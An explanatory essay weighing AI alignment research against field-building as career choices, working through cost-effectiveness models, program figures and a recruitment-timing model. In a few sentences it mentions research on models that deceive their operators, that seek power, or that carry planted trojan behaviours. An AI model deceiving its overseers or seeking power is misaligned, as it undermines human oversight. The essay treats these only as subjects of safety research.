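# Field-building or direct research: how early alignment careers create value

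## The choice between doing alignment research and bringing in others to do it

Alignment research is the technical work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, and of finding out when they don't. Field-building is recruiting, training, mentoring and supporting the people who do this research. Someone starting a career with good technical skills and some patience with other people can often do either. People often argue that field-building is usually the better choice, because a successful recruiter may add several careers to the field instead of the one a researcher contributes.

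Direct research is work whose main product is a finding, method or tool that helps make AI systems safe. In its guide *AI safety technical research*, the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours places most of this work somewhere between empirical and theoretical. Empirical researchers experiment on current models. They might test whether a model will deceive its operators, study its internal workings to learn why it behaves as it does, or design precautions that should hold even if the model turns out to be unsafe. Theorists try to work out what properties a safe system would need, and spend much of their time on proofs. Both kinds of researcher may work at an AI company, a university or a nonprofit, either proposing projects and setting direction or carrying out research that someone else leads.

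Alignment is part of the wider field of AI safety. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers topics ranging from evaluating finished systems and assessing the risk of losing control of them to specifying, building and verifying new ones. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026) defines the field more broadly and includes policy work. A "recruit" in the published figures may therefore not be a researcher.

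### What field-builders do

*Building the field of AI safety*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines field-building as interventions that aim to grow, shape or improve AI safety as an intellectual community. Funders often call much the same thing "capacity-building". In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), Asya Bergal, who makes grants for such work at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), groups most of the successful work into four kinds.

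Writing and video reach the most people, but very unevenly. A few books and blogs have influenced many careers, though Bergal warns that most people who produce content should expect little reach. Student and city groups give newcomers company and someone to argue with. Training programs range from the online courses of BlueDot Impact to MATS, a fellowship that pairs aspiring researchers with experienced mentors. Organisers also run conferences, workshops and retreats. FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* describes a typical large event, which brought together nearly 200 people from companies, universities, governments and safety organisations on July 6. Bergal thinks programs and events can do a good deal without being exceptional, partly because they let newcomers meet professionals. For an ordinary organiser, that makes them a safer choice than writing.

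Direct research and field-building overlap. 80,000 Hours counts managing researchers as field-building, and points out that a professor can spend most of the week on research and still train dozens of students.

The two paths also offer different career benefits. According to a review by 80,000 Hours, the median technical role pays more, published research creates more opportunities outside the field, and moving from direct work into field-building is easier than the reverse. Field-builders, however, get quick feedback, early responsibility and a wide network. Most entrants choose research. The review cites an estimate by Kairos and Constellation, two field-building organisations, that about 2,000 people would train as AI safety research fellows in 2026, compared with around 300 in other kinds of fellowship. It also reports that IAPS, a policy institute, received thousands of applications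 for one round of a fellowship but only a few qualified applications for a job helping to run it.

### The simple argument

Bergal states the simplest case for field-building and calls it naive. Suppose you can spend a little time on direct work, or spend the same time getting an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of their life. The friend's career will probably contribute more than the work you gave up, so you will have nearly doubled your lifetime contribution.

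Bergal says this argument depends on how good the direct work you gave up would have been and how tractable it is to persuade people of similar talent to do such work. Nearly all of Bergal's evidence is about the second. It consists of testimonials and of surveys in which many people working on catastrophic risks named a field-building program among the main influences on their careers. Bergal admits to having no rigorous method for comparing field-building with the direct work forgone, but judges that many of the marginal hires at the larger safety organisations could found a field-building organisation, or be an early employee of one, and would do more good that way. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the nonprofit Redwood Research, was more guarded when Bergal put this to him. He did not know how many of those people have the ability, but thought that any who do should strongly consider it.

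80,000 Hours agrees with Bergal and quotes the claim about marginal hires. But Bergal's team funds 80,000 Hours, and Bergal commented on a draft of the review. Both also work in field-building, presumably because they believe in it. This doesn't make them wrong, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two independent sources.

### Putting numbers on it

The "almost double" in the simple argument is easy to reproduce. Suppose two equally talented friends each have thirty working years ahead and can each produce one unit of research a year. If the first spends a year persuading the second to do alignment research, together they produce 29 + 30 = 59 units. The first would have produced 30 alone, so the persuading multiplies the first friend's lifetime contribution by 1.97. If it took only a month, the factor would be 1.997.

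The multiplier, by contrast, is the research gained by spending a unit of time on field-building, divided by the research that the same time would have produced directly. In the example, a year spent persuading the friend gains 30 units of research and gives up 1, so the multiplier is 30. If persuasion takes only a month, the multiplier is 360. Both "a factor of two" and "a factor of thirty" can therefore describe the effect of recruiting the same friend, depending on whether the figure compares whole careers or single years.

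There is a further slip to avoid. "Recruiting one person" is an outcome, while "spending a year recruiting" is an expense that may buy several recruits or none. The simple argument takes the outcome as given. Somebody who is choosing a job only gets to choose the expense. For that choice the multiplier is better written as

M = (n × a × y) ÷ d

where n is the number of people a year of field-building adds, a is the research each of them produces in a year, y is the number of years each of them works, and d is the research the field-builder would have done in that year. With a and d both at 1 and y at 30, field-building breaks even when n is one-thirtieth. A recruiter who tried for a year with one chance in thirty of success would have lost nothing on average. This is why the argument has such a grip on the people who believe it: even a poor recruiter seems to come out ahead.

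In the simple argument, "adds" should count only the difference from the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the action. If ten graduates of a course take research jobs and nine would have taken them anyway, the course has added one researcher. Suppose the friend in the example would have come to the field unprompted one year later, and would retire on the same date either way. The year of persuasion then adds one unit of research instead of thirty, and the multiplier falls from 30 to 1. No other input to the simple argument can lower the multiplier so much and be so hard to notice, because in both cases an observer sees only that a friend became a researcher after a conversation.

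Such cases are not hard to find. Julian Hazell, who works on AI policy grants at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that a grant and a fellowship made him useful much faster, but that he would probably have entered the field anyway. Ryan Kidd, the director of MATS, wrote in reply to Laura Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) that the program's main goal is to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, rather than to be the sole cause of their getting hired.

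Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, adds a second test that recruiters tend to forget. A placement enlarges the field only if the person would not otherwise have entered it and nobody equally good would have filled the role.

The second test can favor either choice, though. If a safety team would have hired someone nearly as good, then when a researcher turns the job down to run a student group, the team loses only the difference between the two candidates, and d in the formula is smaller than that researcher's own output. 80,000 Hours thinks the gap between the best candidate and the next is often large, particularly for senior posts. It may not be for a junior post with hundreds of applicants, and the trouble IAPS had in finding staff suggests that good field-builders are harder to replace than good junior researchers. But taking a year away from research early in a career may mean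 losing more than that year's output. A person who starts a year late still has to get through the clumsy first year, and the year they lose comes at the end of their career, when their work is presumably better.

A figure can describe the average effect, which is the total effect divided by the total effort, or the marginal effect, which is what one more unit of effort adds. If two organisers bring in twenty people and a third raises the total to twenty-three, the first two average ten each, but the marginal effect of the third is three. Someone deciding whether to become that third organiser should care about the marginal effect.

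The best-known figures in this area are averages. 80,000 Hours reports that BlueDot, which has a team of seven, has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, and that nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety roles. It assumes that the courses made each of the 1,000 about 10% more likely to join the field, which is equivalent to nearly 100 careers, or about fourteen per staff member. If seven people had worked there for the whole five years, that would be close to three careers per staff-year. In the formula above, n would then be 3, when one-thirtieth would be enough. But the 10% is an assumption chosen to look modest, and at 1% n would be 0.3. Leaving out the volunteers and contractors who lead the discussions, and the alumni who will later leave the field, raises the estimate, while leaving out alumni who have yet to find a role lowers it. The average also doesn't directly show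 how much someone would add by accepting a job at BlueDot, because they would be the eighth staff member and would join courses that already run.

### Who makes the choice

People at the start of a career face the choice most starkly, because they are choosing between one job and another. They also tend to know the least about their own research potential, since few of them can predict how good a researcher they would become.

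Established researchers can split their time between research and field-building. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Bergal that the two complement each other, and that people who do direct work should give a larger share of their time to field-building. Shlegeris likewise encourages Redwood's staff to take part. Greenblatt's claim is weaker than Bergal's and easier to accept, because a researcher's first few hours a month of mentoring or speaking at a retreat can be worth more than the same hours of research, even if a full-time move would be a mistake. Field-builders can also split their time, and MATS itself began as a side project of full-time Stanford students.

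Funders also face this choice, and their grants are large enough to shape what everyone else can do. Bergal's team has a third of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmaking staff and gave away over $150 million in 2025. Bergal used to split the week between technical research grants and field-building grants, but left the technical side because the field-building team seemed to have several times the impact, perhaps ten times. Bergal now thinks the technical opportunities look significantly better than they did in 2021. That raises the marginal value of research grants and narrows the gap, even if field-building programs are as good as before.

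In September 2026, Coefficient Giving made one of its largest commitments to field-building so far, $50 million over two years for Kairos, which supports student groups and runs SPAR, a remote program that matches beginners with research mentors. Agustín Covarrubias's *Kairos has raised $50M to build talent infrastructure for AI safety* (2026) explains that the money will pay for a larger staff and a wider range of projects. Until February 2026, Kairos had concentrated on programs in which one more participant costs little. It still had only three staff in January 2026, when its program for student organisers had already grown from 15 people a semester towards its present 100 or more. SPAR is now five times the size it was when Kairos adopted it. This low-cost growth produces a high multiplier if we count participants, but it is weaker evidence of a similar gain in research, because Covarrubias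 also assumes that a small share of participants will account for most of the value, and the mentees added as a program grows may differ from earlier ones.

### What the answer depends on

The simple argument for bringing in a friend assumes that the friend is as able as you, starts at once, stays in the field for life and would never have joined otherwise. Without those assumptions, the argument depends on questions that different people answer very differently.

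- Who would have come anyway, and how much sooner did they arrive?
- How able are the recruits, compared with the person who gave up research to find them? In a field where a few people do much of the valuable work, ten average recruits may not replace one excellent researcher, or one excellent recruit may repay a decade of effort.
- How long do they take to become useful? Covarrubias used to estimate one to three years for the most promising people in Kairos's programs and now puts it at five to nine months, though for SPAR that describes roughly the top tenth. Bergal has seen many newcomers do useful work within a year and worries about delay mainly for high-school students.
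- How many years of useful work remain to them? Thirty is a conventional career. One commenter on Bergal's post, who expects very capable AI by 2028, guesses that half of those who start in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability.
- Do recruits recruit in turn? Kidd helped to run a university group, passed through MATS as a participant and has led it jointly since late 2022. If many people follow such a path, counting only the first recruit understates the gain.
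- Where do they end up? Some go into policy, some leave, and some take jobs making AI systems more powerful, which a doubter would enter in the formula with a minus sign.

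## What one additional researcher is worth

A recruit's value depends on their ability, how long they take to start contributing, how long they stay in the field, and what would have happened without them. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya Bergal weighed these factors by judgement. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, commissioned a model in 2023 that quantifies each one. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) applies the model to four student programs, and the same team applied it to three events for working researchers. The model is more than three years old, and CAIS has closed one of the courses it covers, but nothing published since seems to divide a recruit's value into as many parts.

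### What counts as a year of research

The model's unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist who has average ability for the machine-learning research community, is at the peak of their productivity and stays in the AI profession. The topic must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of inputs designed to make a model fail and of defences against them. Any other year of research counts for more or less than one QARY. For a participant in a program, the expected total over the next 60 years is

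QARYs = s × a × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) × r(t) × p(t) × d(t) × k(t) dt

where t is the number of years since the program began.

- s is scientist-equivalence, the rate at which the modelers would trade an hour of this person's work for an hour of a research scientist's. A professor gets 10, and an engineer or a PhD student gets 0.1.
- a is research ability, with 1 as the average.
- h is the share of a full working year that goes on research.
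- r is the relevance of the topic. Adversarial robustness gets 1. Work on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that somebody has planted in a model, gets 10. Getting models to avoid seeking power gets 100, and topics that CAIS thinks have little bearing on safety get 0.
- p is productivity compared with the person's own peak, about 0.5 for someone halfway through a PhD.
- d is the time discount, which takes 20% off the value of research for each year of delay.
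- k is the probability that the person is still working in AI.

A program's benefit is the total value its participants create with the program minus what they would have created without it. Estimating the second amount requires guessing which jobs and topics they would otherwise have chosen. Because the model multiplies its factors, a tenfold error in any one of them produces a tenfold error in the answer.

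The modelers start with an invented program that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each student has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, so s is 0.02. They graduate in two years and do research until year 60, for a total of 58 working years. They all work on adversarial robustness, and without the program they would have chosen a topic with a relevance of 0. Every other factor is 1.

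0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs per student

10 × 1.16 = 11.6 QARYs in all

11.6 ÷ 0.2 = 58 QARYs per $1 million

The 11.6 is an expected value, and a typical run of this program would produce a very different result. If the students' chances are independent, there is an 82% probability that none of the ten becomes a scientist and the program achieves nothing. In the other 18% of cases, it adds at least one entire career.

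### How the estimate for a student group changes

The modelers then replaced these placeholder values for four programs. The student group is a composite of several expensive, intensive groups at top universities. The stipends pay undergraduates to work on safety research projects. MLSS was CAIS's own summer course for undergraduates, and the Atlas Fellowship gave high-school students a scholarship and a ten-day program. The figures below are QARYs per $1 million, and each row includes the adjustments from the rows above it.

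| Adjustment | Student group | Stipends | MLSS | Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 520 | 560 | 190 | 15 |
| Chance of a research career, and role | 470 | 2,600 | 270 | 39 |
| Ability and topic | 2,800 | 18,000 | 1,000 | 340 |
| Productivity, leaving AI, and time discount | 140 | 340 | 19 | 4.7 |

The student group starts at 520 because it spends little per person. Its $350,000 budget reaches roughly 155 newcomers, or about $2,300 each, compared with $20,000 each in the invented program and around $80,000 each for Atlas.

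The second row replaces the flat 2% with a series of steps: pursuing safety research seriously, getting into a leading PhD program, and finding a post at a strong institution. It also applies the weight of 10 for professors. These changes nearly cancel out for the student group, whose estimate falls slightly to 470.

Then it jumps to 2,800, mostly because the modelers expect the group to move people towards research they consider far more relevant than adversarial robustness. Very little of the rise comes from ability, since they rate the group's undergraduates at about 1 and its PhD students at about 1.5.

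The adjustments in the last row cut the student group's estimate by a factor of 20, to 140. They cut the estimate for the stipends by a factor of about 50 and the one for Atlas by about 70. The student group's estimate falls less because some members are already doing PhDs and will produce research soon, while a high-school student is many years away from doing so.

The group's $350,000 buys 50 QARYs in total, or about a third of a QARY per newcomer. The 170 QARYs in the second row equal about three scientists working 58 years each, so the final 50 come to roughly 17 per additional scientist.

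### The research discount rate

Most of that last cut comes from the research discount rate, which is how much less a year of research is worth if it starts one year later. A student about to start the third year of college needs roughly eight years to finish a PhD. At a 20% discount rate, a year of research done eight years from now is worth 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, of a year done today. For someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable with each year of waiting, that same future year is worth about 4.3 years done today. The two views therefore differ by a factor of about 26 on the value of the same student.

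The discount also reduces the value of the thirty-year career in the simple argument for recruiting a friend. At 20% a year, thirty years of research are worth 5 years of research now if they start today, but 0.84 years if they start in eight years. On this view, someone who gives up a year of equally good research to recruit one college student loses slightly more research value than they gain, before counting any risk that the student drops out.

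The modelers chose a rate of 20% because new research areas tend to grow exponentially at first. Good work matters more when few people are doing it, and early researchers have more say over a field's direction than later ones. The modelers suggest that if mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, had begun a year earlier, it might now have 20% more researchers. They think 30% is also plausible, and that a shorter timeline to very capable AI would raise the rate.

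The modelers acknowledge that others think the most useful safety research needs more advanced models and better concepts than today's researchers have, in which case a later year could be worth more. They reply that the language models of 2023 already showed forms of deception and power-seeking that people could study, and that tests and benchmarks would carry over even to a different kind of AI.

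I don't think either argument is enough to fix a number. The growth argument is strongest for a young area and much weaker for a topic that hundreds of people already work on. On that argument, early research is also valuable partly because it attracts more researchers, so someone who counts those researchers separately should use a lower rate. The argument for waiting gets weaker every year as the more advanced models arrive.

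Changing the rate has little effect on how the student programs rank, because most of them produce researchers at similar times. The exception is the student group, which ranks first at very high rates and ties for last at very low ones. The rate matters much more when comparing a program with research that somebody could do this year.

### Paying a scientist instead

The modelers made that comparison with two hypothetical grants. One pays a scientist $500,000 to work on trojans for a year, and the other pays a PhD student $250,000 to work on them for five years. They assumed that both people would otherwise have worked on something with a relevance of 0, and that the benefit stops when the money runs out.

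| Program | QARYs per $1 million | QARYs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social | 29,000 | 150 | $5,200 |
| NeurIPS workshop | 3,300 | 360 | $110,000 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge (prize) | 390 | 26 | $65,000 |
| Undergraduate stipends | 340 | 17 | $50,000 |
| Scientist, one year | 170 | 84 | $500,000 |
| Student group | 140 | 50 | $350,000 |
| PhD student, five years | 35 | 8.7 | $250,000 |
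| MLSS | 19 | 6.4 | $330,000 |
| Atlas | 4.7 | 43 | $9,000,000 |

By this calculation, the stipends are twice as good as paying the scientist, the student group is slightly worse, and Atlas is 36 times worse.

One reader could not see how a single year of research could be worth 84 years, and wondered whether the modelers had included the people the scientist might later mentor, which they had not. A second reader worked out that the modelers had multiplied a weight of 10 for research on trojans by another 10 for a scientist with 10 times the average ability, which gives 100. A reply on the modelers' behalf confirmed this and explained that small discounts for time and productivity reduce 100 to 84. The estimate for the PhD student starts from the same 100 for each of five years, but the student works at half of peak productivity and counts as a tenth of a scientist, and the time discount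 removes about half of the remaining value. The result is 12.5, or 8.7 with more exact inputs.

So the comparison is between students of roughly average ability and an exceptional scientist. If the scientist also has average ability, the year is worth 8.4 QARYs and the grant buys about 17 QARYs per $1 million. The student group then goes from slightly worse than the scientist to about eight times better, and the stipends become twenty times better. MLSS becomes roughly equal to the scientist, and Atlas remains worse. Another reader looked for the tenfold ability factor in the published code, found every ability setting at 1, and asked where the ten came from, but nobody in the thread answered.

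The modelers' choice has some merit. A funder can read a scientist's papers before making a grant but can't do that for a second-year undergraduate. The modelers note that differences in ability may span several orders of magnitude in hindsight but are much harder to predict.

Lowering the scientist's ability to 1 while leaving the grant at $500,000 isn't quite fair either, because it gives an average researcher a top researcher's budget. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* gives a rough figure of $80,000 for a year's grant to a safety researcher, based on awards by the Long-Term Future Fund, and puts base salaries for technical staff at private organisations at $200,000 to $300,000. At $250,000, an average scientist produces 34 QARYs per $1 million, and the student group produces four times as many. At $80,000, the scientist produces 105, and the group produces about a third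 more.

The scientist's topic matters just as much. If the scientist worked on power-seeking instead of trojans, relevance would rise from 10 to 100 and the grant would buy 1,700 QARYs per $1 million, far more than any of the student programs does.

All these figures are per dollar, but someone choosing a job needs to know what a year of their own work would produce. If the student group takes two people a full year to run, each of them adds 25 QARYs on average. An average scientist who gave up a year of trojans research to do this would have a multiplier of about 3, while the star's would be 0.3. The model therefore supports field-building for the average scientist and research for the star, even though they would run the group equally well.

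The 17 QARYs for each additional scientist equal about two years of trojans research by an average scientist working now. That is a good result for a few months of an organiser's time, but far less than thirty years.

### Who pays the recruits

The model also omits the recruits' later salaries, so the student group's $350,000 pays only for the group, while the scientist's $500,000 pays for the research itself. Whether this omission matters depends on who employs the recruits.

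The value of an additional researcher was the central question in Arb Research's study of AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into small research teams with a mentor. The study estimated that the camp spends roughly $12,000 to $30,000 for each researcher it adds to the field, and described the funder's choice as spending about $40,000 to create a new researcher or $80,000 to support an existing one for a year. If a company or government then hires the recruit, the funder gets all their later research for free. If the recruit applies to the same funder for a grant, another applicant may go unfunded. A reader pointed out that this would be the applicant just above the funding bar, so the gain is the difference in value between the recruit's project and theirs.

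Sam Holton, who carried out the assessment, guessed that adding researchers was worth more than giving established ones more money, but thought this depended on whether people or funds were scarcer. The camp's organisers commissioned the study, and Arb's directors are former participants, though Holton worked independently of them.

After a reader pointed out the CAIS model, one of the study's authors tried converting the camp's results into QARYs. The author first assumed that each recruit cost $30,000 and would do ten years of research, which gave 333 QARYs per $1 million. A commenter objected that at a 20% discount even an endless career is worth only five years, and that the CAIS model gives engineers a tenth of a scientist's weight. The author then discounted the ten years and assumed that only half of the recruits would become scientists, which lowered the figure to about 75. A three-year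 delay before they start would halve it to about 37.

That is lower than the student group's 140, but it excludes any added value from recruits working on a more relevant topic than adversarial robustness. Treated the same way, an average scientist on an $80,000 grant produces about 12.5 QARYs per $1 million. The camp is still three times as cost-effective, provided somebody else pays the recruits.

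### Programs for working researchers

Events for people who already do machine-learning research have the highest scores in the table. The modelers looked at a prize for detecting trojans, and at a workshop and a social at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences.

They expect each event to change people's research only slightly. They guess that the scientists, professors and PhD students who entered the prize contest spent half of their research on trojans and half on topics with a relevance of 0.1, for an average relevance of 5.05. After the contest, they expect 2% of the entrants' research to shift towards trojans, which would raise the average to 5.15. The imaginary grant to the scientist raises relevance from 0 to 10, a hundred times the increase from the contest.

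The events do well because they reach many people at low cost. The prize cost about $300 per participant, the workshop $200 and the social $15. Many workshop and social participants were professors, each of whom counts as ten scientists. Participants could also change their work immediately, so the adjustments for time, productivity and leaving AI cut these estimates by a factor of about 14, compared with 20 to 70 for the student programs.

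The estimate of 29,000 for the social is hard to believe. A reader who went through the code found that, in the model, the social raised the average relevance of an attendee's research by about 25% and added roughly half a QARY per person. The modelers had counted anyone who stayed for more than five minutes as an attendee.

Even if the figure were right, nobody could spend $1 million on socials at the same return per dollar. The social cost $5,200 and produced an estimated 150 QARYs, less than two years of the star scientist's work. The modelers acknowledge that socials are much harder to scale than workshops or prizes.

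The modelers also tried two changes. Cutting $75,000 of award money from the workshop would lose 110 of its 360 QARYs but raise its score from 3,300 to 7,000. A slightly cheaper prize for work on power-seeking would score 9,900, compared with 390 for the trojans prize, mainly because they consider power-seeking ten times as relevant.

### Which inputs were guesses

Nearly all of the model's inputs are guesses, apart from the budgets and some of the attendance figures. The modelers describe their assumptions as "first-pass guesses, not truths set in stone". For most inputs, they took quick estimates from people who had run such programs, then adjusted them to be consistent with one another and with the views of CAIS staff. Atlas's main organizers were too busy to talk to them, and the modelers say they leaned towards optimism to compensate. Several of the programs were CAIS's own, but one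 of these, MLSS, scored low, which suggests that the modelers were not simply favoring their client.

The weakest input is the estimated change in participants' research topics. The modelers asked practitioners what participants worked on before and after each program, then applied CAIS's opinion of how relevant each topic was. One reader said they had no idea why the practitioners believed what they did. The modelers agreed that surveying participants before and after a program would be better, and warned that two reasonable views of topic relevance could lead to final figures that differ by a factor of a thousand.

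None of the less contentious inputs tested, such as fixed costs, wages and graduates' job prospects, changed a student program's score by as much as a factor of three. Tripling the gap between scientists and other research roles, or cutting it to a third, had that large an effect only for the student group, probably because of its PhD students. Errors in the costs and job prospects therefore probably matter little, but the comparison still reverses when one scientist's ability changes from 10 to 1.

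### Other ways to value a researcher

Some people have tried to estimate a researcher's effect on the world, not just the years of research they add. Jordan Taylor (2022), in *Expected impact of a career in AI safety*, divided the chance that alignment researchers as a group avert a disaster by the number of researchers. A commenter objected that this gives the average effect of a researcher, not the marginal effect of adding one more. A field of 500 people probably has much more than half the chance of success that a field of 1,000 would have.

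*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* (2026) also divides the total benefit by the number of researchers, and shows how widely such estimates can vary. In its low case, 10,000 researchers share the credit for a 1% chance of cutting extinction risk by 1%, and each saves 830 years of life. In its median case, 2,500 researchers share the credit for a 50% chance of a 5% cut, and each saves 5 million years of life. Much of this uncertainty cancels out when we compare recruiting with research, because the value of a year of research appears on both sides of the comparison, which is a good reason to use QARYs whatever faults the CAIS model has.

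*What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026), a calculator by a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, uses a similar unit but replaces the gradual discount with a cut-off. It assumes that a research career ends when AI reaches human level, around 2033 by default. Someone who graduates in May 2029 would therefore work for 3.6 years. The calculator counts a new researcher as 0.3 of an average one for the first two years and 0.7 for the next two, so the career comes to 1.7 adjusted years.

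The cut-off date should be treated with caution, because the student later admitted that the January 2026 forecast behind it did not exist and that the forecasters' real estimate dated from 2023. Another reader objected that some safety research may do harm by making AI easier to sell and thus speeding up its development. The published QARY weights don't account for this possible harm, since the lowest weight is 0.

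Still, a short career makes it much harder for a field-builder to break even. With the 1.7 figure, a field-builder must add one person every 1.7 years, instead of one every thirty, to match an average researcher's output. A new graduate gives up only 0.3 of that output in the first year, and at that rate breaks even with one recruit in just under six years of field-building.

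## When recruits recruit in turn: compound growth and the time to stop

The estimates so far count only the research that recruits do themselves. Some recruits later recruit others, as Ryan Kidd of MATS did, and if many do, one early recruiter may account for a good part of a much larger field. But the research has to happen while it can still be useful, so a group that grows this way has to decide when to stop recruiting.

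### Growth first, research later

The philosopher Toby Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, argued that early effort should go mostly into growth and planning, and later effort into research. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Ord expected most of the risk from AI to be decades away.

Ord's reason for delaying research is "nearsightedness", meaning that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell what will help. Somebody who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe may learn that the real danger was elsewhere, that regulation mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Later researchers may also have tools that make the same work easier. Ord thought research done in 2014 on a specific risk could plausibly have less than a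 tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

Recruits, money and political influence keep their value better, because a group can direct them at whatever turns out to matter. Ord also saw reasons to build them up early. A group heading in the wrong direction loses less if it corrects course soon. A degree is useful for more working years if it comes at the start of a career. A growing movement can keep adding a double-digit percentage of members each year until it has reached the people who are easiest to interest. Ord guessed that one early hour of movement building could produce a hundred hours of work later.

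The main consideration on the other side was what Ord calls serial depth. Some research has to happen in sequence, so adding people at the end won't speed it up much. Ord was least sure about this consideration, and noted that examples from business suggest a head start of a couple of years at most.

All this assumed a long wait for human-level AI. In a survey of 174 experts by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among a subgroup of leading AI researchers. That left 25 to 35 years, and Ord expected the best career advice to shift during that time from movement building towards specialist technical work.

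The CAIS modelers take nearly the opposite view of early research. Under their 20% discount rate, a year of research now is worth about nine times as much as a year of research ten years from now, whereas under Ord's figure it is worth less than a tenth as much. But Ord also accepts early research when it helps a movement grow, choose a direction or win academic respect, so the two sides are closer than they appear from these numbers.

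Some readers objected in 2014. One doubted that 25 years was a long time, and pointed out that if most safety research will happen after 2034, someone who works early does a larger share of the total in scenarios where AI arrives earlier than expected. Another warned that a movement may disband, or its members lose interest, before the research phase begins.

Toby Tremlett, who curates posts on the EA Forum, brought the essay back in January 2026 and polled readers on whether the past decade should have had more community growth and less research. The poll covered effective altruism, the movement for doing the most good with one's money and career, not only AI safety. One respondent leaned towards more growth because the movement still lacks the talent and power needed for big problems, but was wary of second-guessing what looked like a success. Another thought it might have been worth copying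 the School for Moral Ambition, which steers people towards meaningful careers. A third based their answer mainly on a belief that people who expect AI soon have too much influence on the debate. Nobody offered data, and it is hard to see what data would settle the question.

Whether field-building or direct research was the better choice over the last decade, the case for direct research is stronger in the next one. Researchers can now experiment on systems much closer to the ones they worry about, so being unable to see far ahead hinders them less than it did in 2014. There is also less time for the field's growth to compound.

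### When to stop recruiting

A small model shows how much the remaining time matters. It is only an illustration, and its assumptions are generous to recruiting.

Suppose a group of N people has T years until a deadline, after which research no longer helps. A share s of the group recruits, and each recruiter adds g people a year, so g plays the part that n played in the earlier formula for the multiplier. Everyone else produces one unit of research a year. New members are as able as old ones and start at once. Then

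dN/dt = g × s × N

total research = ∫₀ᵀ (1 − s) × N dt

and the group chooses s at each moment to make the total as large as possible.

Take one member when τ years remain. A year of research adds 1 unit. A year of recruiting adds roughly g people, and if each of them does research until the deadline, they add g × τ units between them. Recruiting wins as long as g × τ is greater than 1, so it stops winning when

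τ = 1 ÷ g

Before that point, the case for recruiting is even stronger, because new members can recruit too. In the model, the tenth recruiter is as useful as the first, so the same choice is best for every member. Everyone recruits until the switch date, 1/g years before the deadline, and then everyone does research.

If a recruiter adds one person every four years (g = 0.25), the group switches four years before the deadline. At g = 2.5, it switches about five months (0.4 years) before. These rates are close to the 0.3 and 3 careers per staff-year derived from 80,000 Hours' figures for BlueDot, which differ in how much credit they give the courses.

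The table gives results per founding member for g = 0.25. The last column is the multiplier for an hour of recruiting at the start, if the group then follows the best plan.

| Years to deadline | Research if nobody recruits | Research with the best switch date | Research hours gained per early recruiting hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 18 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 218 | 55 |
| 30 | 30 | 2,660 | 665 |

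Ord's figure of a hundred hours was therefore plausible for 2014. At g = 0.25, an hour of recruiting yields a hundred hours of research when about 22 years remain, and Ord assumed at least 25. With ten years left, the same hour yields 4.5 hours of research, of which 2.5 come from the first recruits. With five years left, the best plan does less than 3% better than only doing research.

At the higher rate, g = 2.5, a group of 100 with five years to the deadline would recruit for 4.6 years and reach nearly ten million people. No field can keep up that rate, and a later section discusses how many people a field could eventually hold. But the five-month switch date requires only that a recruiter can still add 2.5 people a year when the deadline is close, however much the group has grown.

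### What moves the switch date

People leave. If a fraction a of the members drops out each year, a recruit who joins with τ years to go can expect to do only (1 − e^(−aτ)) ÷ a years of research, and the switch date becomes

τ = −ln(1 − a/g) ÷ a

With 5% attrition and g = 0.25, the group should switch to direct research about 4.5 years before the deadline instead of 4. At g = 2.5, the switch moves by only days. When g is no greater than the attrition rate a, recruiting is never worthwhile, however distant the deadline. With 5% leaving each year, the average career lasts twenty years, so a recruiter who needs twenty years or more to find one person can't make up for the research they didn't do.

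A research discount rate enters the formula in the same way as attrition but has a much larger effect. At the CAIS rate of 20%, a group with g = 0.25 should switch to research ten years before the deadline. With the 5% attrition as well, it should never recruit. If research instead becomes 20% more valuable with each year of waiting, which is closer to Ord's view, the group should recruit until three years before the deadline. Two groups that agree on how well they recruit can therefore disagree by seven years about when to stop, or disagree about whether to recruit at all.

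The switch comes earlier by however long recruits must train before they can do anything useful. Half a year of training, which is near the fast end of Kairos's estimate, barely matters at g = 0.25 but more than doubles the lead time at g = 2.5.

The model also assumes that everyone can change jobs overnight. An organiser who recruits until five months before the deadline would have no time to become a researcher, and moving from organising to research is harder than moving the other way. A real field could partly avoid this problem by sending its newest members into research and leaving experienced organisers where they are.

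### Why a field does both at once

Real fields never put everyone into recruiting, and it would be unwise to do so. The first organiser at a university finds the students who were already curious, so the fifth has to persuade the rest. Suppose R recruiters together add 2√R people a year, so that 4 recruiters add 4 people and 100 add 20. The hundredth recruiter then adds only about a tenth of a person a year.

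When ten years remain, a recruiter breaks even by adding a tenth of a person a year, since 0.1 × 10 = 1. A field of a thousand people should therefore have 100 of them recruiting and 900 doing research. With five years left, the weakest remaining recruiter has to add a fifth of a person a year, and the number of recruiters falls to 25. With one year left, only one recruiter should remain. The rule is the same as before, but people switch to research at different times, starting with the weakest recruiters.

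An uncertain deadline is another reason to mix recruiting and research, but only for a group that cares about more than its expected total. Suppose g = 0.25 and the deadline is equally likely to come in three years or in fifteen. The expected total is highest if everyone recruits for the first three years. The group then produces about 63 years of research per founding member if the deadline comes in fifteen years, but none if it comes in three.

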